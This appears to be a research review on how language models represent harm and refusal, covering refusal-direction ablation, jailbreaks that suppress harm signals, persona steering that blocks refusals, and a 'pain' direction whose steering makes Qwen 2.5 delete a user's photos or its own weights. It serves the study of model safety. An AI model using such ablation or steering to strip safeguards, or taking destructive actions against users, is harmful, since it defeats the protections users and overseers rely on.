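This is causal evidence because only the activations change, while the request and the question stay the same. If the harmfulness direction only pushed the model towards words of refusal, adding it to the cake request would have strengthened the "No". The model answered "Certainly" instead, so the direction must affect something closer to the model's judgement of the request.

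The test is less informative about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a natural word for refusing. When a reader of the researchers' post asked whether such a "No" counted as a refusal, one of the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly elicits refusing words, and that without the forced choice the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "no". The bomb request supports that reading, since adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" but is unlikely to have made the bomb seem harmless. The refusal direction may leave the model's judgement unchanged, but this test can't establish that, because the direction also affects the wording of the answer.

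A partial replication by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gave mixed results. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter run that included random directions of the same length.

### Recognition without refusal

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, it should be possible to disrupt refusal while recognition continues. The mistakes in the first experiment suggest this, and so do some jailbreaks, which weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. But *HARC* (2026) reports that other kinds of jailbreak suppress the harmfulness direction, so a model that complies may not have recognised the harm.

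A cleaner case comes from models that pass each token through the same layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) measured what happens when such models make fewer passes than usual. After one pass, the 1.4-billion-parameter model Ouro kept 96 per cent of its harm detection, measured by how far a probe exceeded chance, but only 16 per cent of its refusal gap, which measures how far its refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After two passes, harm detection was at its full level and the refusal gap at 78 per cent. Making fewer passes also makes the models worse at ordinary tasks, and refusal clearly fell faster than task ability in only one of the three models tested. Some of the lost refusal may therefore reflect a general difficulty in producing good answers, though that can't be the main problem after two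 passes, when over 99 per cent of the answers passed a text-quality check.

*SafeDepth* (2026) describes a smaller intervention, which skips a single layer in the second half of the model. For some prompts that a probe at the model's midpoint had identified as harmful, this turned a refusal into harmful compliance. Under the strictest scoring, it happened for only six combinations of prompt and layer, so the result shows that later computation can determine whether the model refuses, but not how often it does so.

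The language of a request can also affect whether a model refuses after recognising harm. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in Turkish, Hindi and other languages with moderate amounts of training data, probes still detected harm in many requests that the models went on to answer.

None of this explains how harm recognition leads to refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared the two parts of each layer, attention and the feed-forward network, across 18 pairs of base and chat models. Attention already carried the stronger harm signal in the base models, and after safety training the feed-forward networks contributed most to refusal. Changing attention in earlier layers shifted the refusal signal, and the shift shrank substantially when the researchers restored the original output of the later feed-forward networks. This is good evidence that harm recognition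 contributes to refusal, though the split between attention and feed-forward networks may be less clear. Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal at the last token of the prompt in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and attributed only 38 per cent of it to feed-forward networks. The rest came from a large number of attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention. The two studies measured contributions differently, so their results may not conflict.

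A third result is harder to fit into a simple chain from harm to refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, harm was most distinct in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal grew until the last layers and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. When the researchers added the harm direction at one middle layer, its effect on refusal words faded within about two layers and never reached the output. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, by contrast, steering along harmfulness did produce refusals. The difference could come from the model or from the strength and position of the steering. It could also be that the harm direction that best separates prompts isn't always the one later layers use, as with the truthfulness probes described earlier.

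### What remains after refusal is gone

Reblitz-Richardson tested the two-step account in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by removing the refusal direction from the weights of one layer in each model. Besides the refusal rate, Reblitz-Richardson then measured whether new probes could still distinguish different kinds of moral content in the activations, the effective number of dimensions that this content occupied, and which of two moral judgements the model chose in each of 48 scenarios.

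| Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy of moral probes | Dimensions of moral content | Accuracy on 48 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.575 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 5 → 5 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 5 → 5 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 5 → 5 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing altogether, and their moral judgement changed no more than it did under random ablations. OLMo gave two more correct answers and Qwen three fewer, but there were so few scenarios that a small real decline in either model could have gone unnoticed.

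Llama gave 29 correct answers instead of 36, although it still refused almost half of the harmful requests. Ablating random directions left its accuracy at about 0.75, so general damage can't explain the drop. At half strength, the ablation aimed at refusal had already reduced Llama's correct answers by about four, while its refusal rate was still 0.90. The edit therefore affected moral judgement before it visibly affected refusal.

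Llama's remaining refusals may be due more to the edit than to the model. Arditi and colleagues had reduced refusals to 1 per cent in the closely related Llama 3 8B by ablating the refusal direction throughout the network.

To explain why Llama differs, Reblitz-Richardson examined what information refusal depends on, using matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Copying part of the activation from one request into the other shows how much that part contributes to the difference between them. In OLMo, copying 16 dimensions of moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the moral-judgement signal, but only 24 per cent of the effect on the refusal signal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and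 make little use of the model's wider moral knowledge, which would explain why removing refusals left its moral judgement intact.

In Llama, a similar experiment at an earlier layer reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement. If refusal and judgement both depend on the same broad moral content, the refusal direction will contain some of it, and ablating that direction will damage judgement too. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few models that differ in many other ways. Even within OLMo, the difference between refusal and judgement is uncertain. With 42 pairs, its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle it.

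Results from OLMo suggest that safety training builds most of the refusal direction anew, whereas the refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues found in base models suggested that it reuses an existing representation. Reblitz-Richardson built a direction from the same kinds of prompts in OLMo's base model, and its cosine with the finished refusal direction was only 0.155, though still above chance. The main directions for moral content, however, form before safety training and persist through it with one rotation of about 40 degrees.

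### What a perfect probe can hide

The moral probes scored 1.0 before and after ablation in all three models, including the one whose judgement got worse. They also scored 1.0 at every stage of OLMo's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, so their scores didn't reflect the 40-degree rotation either. A probe that already scores 1.0 can't show improvement, and its score may stay the same despite a considerable loss.

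Suppose harmful requests have values between 9 and 11 along some direction, and harmless ones have values between −1 and 1. A probe separates them perfectly. If an edit moves the harmful requests to between 2 and 4, a new probe will still separate them perfectly. But a later layer that responds only to values above 5 will now treat every request as harmless, so the model no longer uses the difference that the probe detects.

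If ablation removes only one of several directions that carry the same information, a probe trained on the edited model will use the others, even if the rest of the model cannot. A better test would apply the original probe to the edited model and report how far apart the two groups are, as well as whether they overlap.

Even a perfectly accurate probe may detect a distinction that has no effect on a model's behaviour. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Codestral Mamba, a coding model that had little safety training and rarely refuses. A probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 1.00, but amplifying the refusal direction never made the model refuse before its output broke down. The model distinguished the requests but had almost no refusal behaviour for that distinction to trigger.

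It can also be unclear what a harm probe has learned to detect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports on Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard flagged 26 per cent of a set of harmful requests, and 91 per cent when it was steered along a direction for blunt wording. A direction for blunt wording built entirely from harmless prompts raised the share to 70 per cent at the same strength, while random directions had almost no effect. This result comes from one classifier, but it means that high accuracy on openly worded requests is weak evidence that a model recognises harmful intent. This matters for agents that have to notice harm in ordinary-looking actions, where there is no blunt wording to detect.

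### A harm direction that also affects refusal

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, removed a harm direction and then counted refusals. They fitted a separate direction at each layer to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, using a version of difference-in-means that corrects for variation within each group. For harmful prompts, the activation along these directions starts near zero, rises through the middle layers and is highest in the late ones, while for safe prompts it stays roughly flat.

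They then removed the direction at one layer at a time while testing the models on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse. At the layer where the harm signal rose fastest, this reduced the refusal rate from 94.5 to 61.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 93.0 to 58.5 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. The rate fell by at most 5.5 points at an early layer and 6.5 at a late layer. They did not test random directions as a control, but the small effects at other layers make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have reduced refusals as much.

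Refusals may have fallen because the model partly stopped recognising harm, the first step in the two-step account. The labels support this reading, since Mohammad and Bayazıt sorted the prompts by harm and not by the model's response. But the direction may also capture refusal, because they took the activations from the last token of the prompt, where *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that requests group by whether the model will refuse them.

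The pattern across layers is consistent with the direction representing either recognition of harm or refusal. Removing recognition of harm in late layers should have little effect if earlier layers have already determined that the model will refuse. But Reblitz-Richardson's ablations of the refusal direction also worked best near the middle of the network, so a direction that represented refusal could show the same peak. The direction is probably a mixture of the two. Asking the edited models whether the requests could cause harm would help to separate them, as would testing the direction on harmful requests that the models answer.

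The size of the drop also doesn't show how much of the direction represents recognition. A fall to about 60 per cent, rather than to zero, doesn't establish that the direction represents something other than refusal, because single-layer ablation can mislead even when a direction is known to control refusal. Removing OLMo 3's refusal direction from the weights eliminated refusal, but when Reblitz-Richardson removed the same direction from the activations at a single layer, the refusal rate rose from 62 to 78 per cent. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had refused, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions.

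### What other behaviours could draw on

There is fairly good evidence that models still recognise harm after they lose refusal, but little of it comes from models whose refusal was ablated. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that the harmfulness signal was almost unchanged in models fine-tuned, rather than ablated, to accept harmful instructions. Reblitz-Richardson did ablate refusal, but then measured moral content rather than the harm direction, and the two overlap only in part. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, roughly 85 per cent of the harm direction lies outside the moral directions. A model could therefore, in principle, keep its moral knowledge and lose the signal that marks a request as harmful.

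Recognising harm also seems to be separate from the ability to produce harmful text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed at most about 0.001 per cent of the weights in three chat models, the ones that contributed most to harmful answers. The models became much worse at giving such answers, even under jailbreaks, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. When the researchers also prevented the models from refusing, the models often produced incoherent text. A model that neither refuses nor causes harm may therefore have lost the ability to cause it, and anyone who counted only outcomes would mistake this for harm-avoidance.

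If harm recognition does survive ablation, exit and harm-avoidance could continue too, provided that they depend on the harmfulness signal and not on the later refusal signal. Llama's results suggest that ablation could also damage the judgement an agent relies on to choose between a harmful and a harmless action. But none of these experiments let a model leave a conversation or choose between actions, so they don't show that either behaviour uses the surviving signal. Codestral Mamba hardly ever refused, although its harm signal was almost perfectly readable, and a model could likewise recognise harm without leaving or choosing the safer action because of it.

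## Choosing between harmful and harmless actions

Researchers can spot many refusals by their wording, but to measure harm-avoidance they have to give a model a choice of actions. *ABHBench* (2026) does this with a story in which models decide what the characters do. The order of the options hardly affected the models' decisions. Some decisions are difficult to classify because a harmful action can also protect someone. GPT-4.1 took one character's gun every time, and its decisions eventually led to that character's death. *ABHBench* treats this as a willingness to go to extremes to protect others, though it could also count as a failure of harm-avoidance.

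Tagliabue and colleagues gave the model a simpler choice, described earlier, between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that turns on a desk lamp. The model has no good reason to choose the harmful button. The same model also chose whether to carry out a harmful request and whether to end a conversation. The researchers steered it along the same direction in each case, so harm-avoidance can be compared with exit and with something close to refusal.

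### Finding a pain direction

The direction came from research on whether models represent pain separately from other negative states. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents many emotions, so a simple contrast between painful and neutral sentences would also pick up fear, sadness and anger. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain, broadly defined to include grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The other five are controls without pain: threats, anger and disgust, bad events in the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral statements. Every sentence ended in "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon.

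They started with the difference in means between pain and all the controls, a vector v. They then found the directions u₁ to u_k along which the control sentences varied most, enough of them to account for half of the variance, and subtracted v's component along each:

v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (u_k·v)u_k

This is the same subtraction as in ablation, but applied to the direction instead of an activation. It stops large differences among ordinary sentences from dominating the result.

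The method worked in all 25 open models tested, which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. On held-out sentences, the direction distinguished pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. It did about as well in base models as in chat models, so it probably forms during pretraining. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson traced most of the refusal direction in OLMo 3 to later training.

The pain direction may partly represent injury, because sentences about painless injuries scored higher on it than the other controls, though well below painful ones. Its cosines with fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21) are low largely because its construction subtracts control sentences that express those states. Building all the directions against neutral sentences alone raised the cosines to 0.58 and 0.77. The pain direction therefore excludes most of what pain shares with fear and anger. Its closest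 neighbour is sadness, with a cosine of 0.38, so sadness is the most informative comparison in the choice experiments.

The direction also responds to how users treat the model. Activations along it were higher when a user insulted, threatened or repeatedly rejected the model than in neutral conversations, and lower when the user described their own grief or illness. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) compared identically worded insults and threats aimed at the model, a coworker or the user, and found a less consistent pattern. Those aimed at the model raised the activation most in only some early and middle layers. In most later layers, those aimed at people raised it more.

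### The two-button task

Tagliabue and colleagues tested choices in three sizes of Qwen 2.5. When asked about their own states, the released models tended to deny that an AI has feelings, and the larger two rarely engaged with the buttons. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all three on 1,684 examples that discouraged such denials without mentioning pain or buttons.

In each trial, the model reads a description of two buttons and a user message containing praise, a neutral request or a harmful request. It must then reply with a button's name, such as "violet" or "guitar". The buttons have names like these because many models prefer options labelled A or 1. While the model reads and answers, the researchers add the pain direction to each token's activation at one layer. The added vector is more than half as long as a typical activation at that layer, so the comparison with random directions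 is especially important.

The task was originally a test of relief-seeking, based on experiments in which injured animals choose to take painkillers. One button supposedly relieved the model's pain but deleted the user's photos, while the other did nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model pressed the first button in 55 per cent of trials when steered along the pain direction, 15 per cent when steered along random directions and never without steering. On its own, this result suggests that the model harms the user to escape its own state, though it might still be averse to harm but willing to accept it for a benefit.

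Later controls ruled out relief-seeking. When the button only deleted the photos and offered no relief, the steered model pressed it more often, in 75 per cent of trials. When relief harmed nobody, the model chose it less often under the pain direction (56 per cent) than without steering (86 per cent). The model pressed a button again more often if the first press had left the steering on, but this difference was almost as large with random directions (52 percentage points) as with the pain direction (58). Tagliabue and colleagues report that Allchin and colleagues (2026), in an independent replication, also concluded that the choices came from steering rather than relief-seeking.

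A test outside the button task also found no relief-seeking. OLMo 2 32B had a tool that reset its state, but was not told what the tool did. It used the tool on 2 to 5 per cent of turns when steered along the pain direction, compared with 7 to 9 per cent when steered along a random one. The model may not have learned what the tool did. But in earlier runs, it used the tool on 21 to 35 per cent of turns when steered along a more general direction for negative feeling. Those runs are not directly comparable, but they suggest that such a model can sometimes learn to remove a direction.

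### Three behaviours under the same steering

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model. Most figures come from 404 choices, with the order of the buttons balanced.

| Action chosen | Alternative | Unsteered | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | Turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos | Do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
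| Delete the user's photos | Delete the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the model's own weights | Turn on a desk lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Carry out a harmful request | Decline it | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| End the conversation | Continue it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Send a false answer | Send the accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Without steering, the model never deletes the photos, but under the pain direction it deletes them in most trials, whatever the alternative. Fear has little more effect than random directions, and often less. Under sadness, the model deletes the photos in about 60 per cent of trials when the alternative is to do nothing or delete spam, but in only 10 per cent when the alternative is to turn on the lamp. It isn't clear why, since deleting spam is no more harmful than turning on a lamp. When the choice is between deleting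 its own weights and turning on the lamp, the model deletes the weights in 36 per cent of trials under sadness, against 15 per cent under random directions. This is still far less often than under pain.

The earlier comparison with random directions showed that much of the effect on declining a harmful request is not specific to pain. Sadness raised compliance almost as much as pain did. Declining may be easier to disrupt than the choice to leave the photos alone. The model declined by pressing a button, so the test doesn't show whether it would still have written a refusal to the same request in a chat.

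Exit barely changed, rising from 0.5 per cent (which the table rounds to zero) to 4 per cent, or about 16 choices in 404. The apparent dissociation between exit and harm-avoidance may reflect their opposite starting points. The unsteered model almost always avoided harm and almost never left, so steering could greatly reduce harm-avoidance but could not noticeably reduce exit, even if the pain direction suppresses both. A fairer test would use conversations that the unsteered model leaves about half the time.

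The result is still evidence that the pain direction doesn't make a model leave, because steering strong enough to destroy harm-avoidance produced few exits. Such an effect had seemed plausible because the direction is active when a user insults the model, a situation where leaving would make sense. The experiment can't show whether exit would replace harm-avoidance, because none of these choices let the model leave instead of deleting the photos.

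### What the steered model is responding to

A general breakdown doesn't explain the harmful choices. The steered 32-billion-parameter model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and 99.6 per cent of simple two-option questions. It almost never chose to send the user a false answer, and it agreed with a user's false claim less often than when steered with random directions. Steering also made it less likely to turn on the lamp or send a compliment when the alternative was to do nothing, so it did not favour action over inaction in general.

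Tagliabue and colleagues also tried 100 more random directions on four of the choices. A typical random direction produced the harmful choice in 5 to 21 per cent of trials, compared with 76 to 94 per cent for the pain direction, and no more than 5 of the 100 matched pain on any of the four. On the five buttons that promised relief as well as harm, 22 of the 100 random directions had an average effect at least as large as pain's. The effect on photos and weights is therefore specific to pain, or to directions that few random draws resemble, while the effect on the original relief buttons is only partly specific to it.

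Steering seems to draw the model towards the harmful button whatever the question, rather than make it prefer harm. The researchers asked the model which button was better to press and, separately, which was worse. Without steering, it always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. With steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. It never named the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse, as a model that consistently preferred harm would.

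Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction weakens the influence of consequences on the model's decisions. A simpler explanation is that it makes the model favour options whose content resembles pain. It makes words such as "hurt", "guilt" and "rejected" more likely, and losing photos of one's children is closer in meaning to these than turning on a lamp is. This would account for the model giving the same answer to opposite questions, but it doesn't explain why sadness, which is also close in meaning to loss, so rarely leads the model to choose deleting the photos over turning on the lamp.

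If steering weakens the influence of consequences on the model's choices, the model may still recognise that deleting the photos is harmful but no longer act on it. If steering instead makes the model favour painful content, its choices would reveal little about what normally keeps it from causing harm. Asking the steered model whether each action would hurt the user, as *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* did for requests, would show whether it still recognises harm.

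### Dose, button order and fine-tuning

The effect depends on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength used for the table, most choices stayed within a few points of their unsteered rates. At one and a half times that strength, choices depended heavily on which button came first. For example, when the model could delete the photos or do nothing and the delete button came first, it deleted them in 95 per cent of trials at the table's strength but in only 40 per cent at the higher strength. When the delete button came second, the deletion rate rose to 71 per cent at the higher strength. The strength used for the table is therefore close to the point where steering stops producing consistent choices.

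Ferrara found strong order effects even at the original strength. A 32-billion-parameter model without the fine-tuning, steered with the pain direction, chose a relief button that also deleted photos in 92 per cent of trials when that button came first and 16 per cent when it came second. Unsteered models seem less sensitive to order, at least in *ABHBench*. Balancing the order keeps position from favouring either button overall, but the steered model's choices still depend on the order.

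The pain direction never had such an effect without artificial steering. Tagliabue and colleagues gave the model 140 conversations in which the user insulted, gaslit or dismissed it, and then offered it the button that deletes the photos. These conversations activate the pain direction, but the model never pressed the button in 560 choices. The natural activation may be too weak, or other parts of the model may counteract it. A milder harmful option might have given a different result.

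The fine-tuning could also have made the models easier to disrupt. Ferrara tested this by repeating the choice between the photos and the lamp in models with and without the fine-tuning.

| Model | Unsteered | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.7% | 28.2% | 19.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 1.7% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 29.2% | 80.2% |
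| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 83.4% |

With the pain direction applied, the larger model deleted the photos about as often without fine-tuning as with it, so fine-tuning doesn't explain the main result. But fine-tuning made the larger model less sensitive to the random direction and to sadness, which made the effect of pain look more specific. In the smaller model, pain exceeded the random direction by only 14 to 16 points. Ferrara used only one random direction, so the differences between pain and random directions are less certain than they would be with many.

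Both studies tested harmful choices only in Qwen 2.5, and the effect isn't necessarily more specific to pain in a larger version of the model. Tagliabue and colleagues found that steering the 72-billion-parameter version towards pain made it delete the photos in 51 per cent of choices when the alternative was to do nothing, compared with 54 per cent for sadness. Steering also lowered this model's accuracy on simple two-option questions from 100 to 76.5 per cent, so general disruption may explain some of its harmful choices.

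### Removing the pain direction

Steering shows what too much of the pain direction does, but not whether a model's normal replies depend on it. To test this, Tagliabue and colleagues removed the direction from the weights of all 25 models and gave them 100 conversations of the kinds that had activated it most, including gaslighting, insults and accusations of moral failure. They repeated the test with other ablation methods. In 24 models, the replies were essentially unchanged.

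The exception was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke. When a user wrote that the model thought and felt nothing, the edited model answered "That's a good one!" Removing the main pain direction led to such replies in 17 of 100 conversations. Removing both that direction and a second one, built from more rigidly worded sentences, led to 26. The model never replied this way before the edit, or after removing fear, negative emotion or a random direction.

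The unchanged replies are hard to interpret. Before the edit, most models had agreed with the hostile user or explained that an AI has no feelings, so there was little distress for the edit to remove. Replies to insults also don't measure harm-avoidance, and the paper reports no button choices from the edited models. Even if it did, a model that already avoids harm should still avoid it after the removal of a direction that causes harmful choices when it is too strong. It would be more informative to remove the pain direction while steering along sadness. If the model then stopped deleting photos, sadness must have been acting through the component it shares with pain.

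### The refusal direction and the choice of actions

If the pain direction pointed away from the refusal direction, steering along the pain direction would also weaken refusal, and the collapse of harm-avoidance might be part of the same effect. No published study appears to have compared the pain direction with a validated refusal direction. Ferrara made a rough comparison using 20 mild requests that assistants commonly decline and 20 matched harmless ones. The cosine between the pain direction and the difference between the two sets was at most 0.05 in absolute value in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for two random directions. Adding the pain direction to harmless requests shifted them along this difference by at most 3 and 7 per cent of the gap between the two sets, about as much as adding a random direction did.

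This suggests little overlap, but Ferrara didn't check whether the models refused the requests or whether the difference between the two sets controls refusal. The choice of prompts matters too, as the conflicting cosines for safety and knowledge refusals in Gemma 2 9B showed. Ferrara also used smaller models than the one in which harm-avoidance collapsed most clearly. Even if the cosine were zero, refusal and the choice of actions could still depend on the same later step.

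*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) continues Reblitz-Richardson's work on the narrow harm signal behind refusals in OLMo 3. It used behavioural tests to measure the gap between what the model judges to be right and what it chooses to do. If the model's actions depended on the same harm signal as refusal, the gap should be smallest where the wrong action would harm someone. Instead, the gap for scenarios involving harm to a third party was in the middle of the range. The test could reliably detect only differences in the gap of about 0.40 or more, so it doesn't rule out a weaker connection.

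An intervention would be more conclusive than this comparison of scenarios, but there seems to be no published test of whether refusal-ablated models still choose harmless actions over harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson asked such models for moral judgements in 48 scenarios, which can differ from their actions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, measured choices, but in a betting task that involved no harm. The unedited Gemma and Qwen models made 10,800 decisions without refusing, yet the refusal-ablated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen.

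Removing the refusal direction can therefore change decisions unrelated to refusal. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident, so at least some of its side effects depend on the model. If a refusal-ablated model began to choose harmful actions, this alone wouldn't show that refusal and harm-avoidance share a representation, because the edit might have changed its decisions in some other way, as it did in the betting task.

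The choice between the photos and the lamp would make a good test because the unedited 32-billion-parameter model never deletes the photos, so even a small change would be noticeable. Researchers could compare a refusal-ablated version with one that had a random direction ablated. They would also need to vary the button descriptions, because "permanently deletes" states the harm openly, whereas an agent with access to a user's files may see only a command and a folder name.

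## Personas and emotional states that shift several behaviours at once

Refusal and harm-avoidance could change together because both depend on something earlier in the model, perhaps the character it is playing or its representation of an emotional state, even if no single direction controls both. Desperation, for example, may lead a person to lie, cut corners and shout at colleagues, though these are different behaviours. If refusal, exit and harm-avoidance share a cause of this kind, changing the character or emotional state should affect all three.

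### The default assistant character

A base model can continue a text in almost any character's voice, and later training teaches it to play mainly one, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to leviathan, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations over each role's replies to get one vector per role. The Assistant axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally, minus the average of the role vectors.

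They then gave the models 1,100 prompts telling them to play characters likely to help with something harmful. The models gave harmful replies to between 65 and 89 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they got the harmful questions without a character to play. Steering towards the Assistant end of the axis greatly reduced harmful replies. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models more often gave a harmless answer instead. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against businesses without steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Steering therefore changed the content of the answers more than the refusal rate, as one would expect if a persona affects the two separately.

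In another experiment, the model played a role while answering an unrelated question and then received a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often its second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role itself also matters. The model gave more harmful replies as a "demon" than as an "angel", although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

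Models also drift along this axis when no one has told them to play a role. Coding and writing tasks kept them near the Assistant end, while users' emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on themselves moved them away from it. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. If exit depended on this axis alone, a user's fifth hostile message should have about the same effect as an identical first one. A model that leaves only after repeated pressure must also be using other information.

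### A compliant persona that blocks refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested a narrower persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers built a "compliant persona" direction from the difference in mean activations between instructions to answer fully and instructions to withhold information and refuse. Adding it at one late layer cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent in Llama and from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent in Qwen. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction and, separately, by ablating the persona direction.

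| Intervention in Llama | Refused | Flagged as harmful | Neither | Harmful detail (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.05 |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 0.61 |
| Persona added, refusal added earlier | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 0.01 |
| Persona added, refusal added later | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 0.65 |
| Persona added, then ablated at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.07 |
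| Persona added, then ablated two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 0.29 |
| Persona added, random direction ablated two layers later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 0.59 |

Replies in the "neither" column contained no refusal phrase and nothing the classifiers flagged, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. The last column gives a language model's rating of how much useful harmful information the replies contained.

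Adding the refusal direction before the persona direction hardly helped, while adding it afterwards restored some refusals. The study concludes that the persona acts as a gate. The model still computes a refusal signal, but the persona keeps it from reaching the output. Suppose the model refuses when its final signal exceeds 4, and

final signal = g × s + a

where s is the signal from earlier layers, g is the share that the persona lets through, and a is anything added after the gate. With g = 1 and s = 8, the model refuses. If a compliant persona lowers g to 0.1, the final signal is 0.8, and doubling s raises it only to 1.6. Adding 5 after the gate gives 5.8, and the model refuses again. If the persona instead subtracted a fixed amount from the signal, adding to it earlier or later should help about equally.

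The contrast between adding the refusal direction early and adding it late would therefore be good evidence for a gate, but the early result is hard to interpret. Classifiers flagged 95.8 per cent of the replies, yet these contained almost no harmful detail, so they can't have been ordinary compliance. One classifier takes both the request and the reply as input, so the request may have triggered its flags. Adding the refusal direction early also seems to interfere with refusal itself. Ablating the persona direction two layers after its addition restored refusals to 85.9 per cent, but only to 31.9 per cent when the researchers had also added the refusal direction early. They acknowledge that early addition can cause a separate failure, and base their conclusion on the ablations.

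The recovery to 96.8 per cent is less informative than it looks, because it comes from ablating the persona direction at the layer where the researchers had just added it:

(h + αv̂) − [v̂·(h + αv̂)]v̂ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

The steering strength α cancels out, leaving the ordinary model with its own persona component ablated at that layer. The result shows that Llama can refuse without this component there. Ablating two layers later is a better test, because the layers in between can act on the added vector. This restored most refusals, while ablating a random direction at that layer restored none. Four layers after the addition, ablating the persona direction restored refusals only to 49.8 per cent. The persona's effect seems to stay mostly along its own direction at first and then spread to parts of the activation that the ablation doesn't remove. Qwen showed a similar pattern.

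A signal added late can thus still prevent a refusal. The researchers chose the layer, so this doesn't show where personas normally act. It is also unclear how far the direction represents a character, since half of its contrast came from instructions to refuse and withhold. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which the researchers take to rule out simple cancellation. But a long vector can subtract a lot even at a small cosine. For example, adding a vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 removes 3.6 units along the refusal direction. Steering with the persona direction after subtracting its refusal component would test whether cancellation explains the result.

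If the gate exists, exit might pass through it too, and a compliant persona would then make a model less likely to leave. Exit could also branch off before the gate, in which case it would remain. The broader assistant character is more likely to remain after refusal is removed, at least initially, because ablating the refusal direction removes very little of the model's position along the Assistant axis. The cosine between the two was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen.

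### An axis for how well things are going

A persona direction built from instructions also reflects the meaning of those instructions. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to avoid this by training models on a task with as little meaning as possible. The models moved through a maze of emoji, where a ruler earned a reward, a card index brought a penalty and a receipt brought almost no penalty. According to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, the model read which emoji lay in each direction and replied with a compass letter. The main model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

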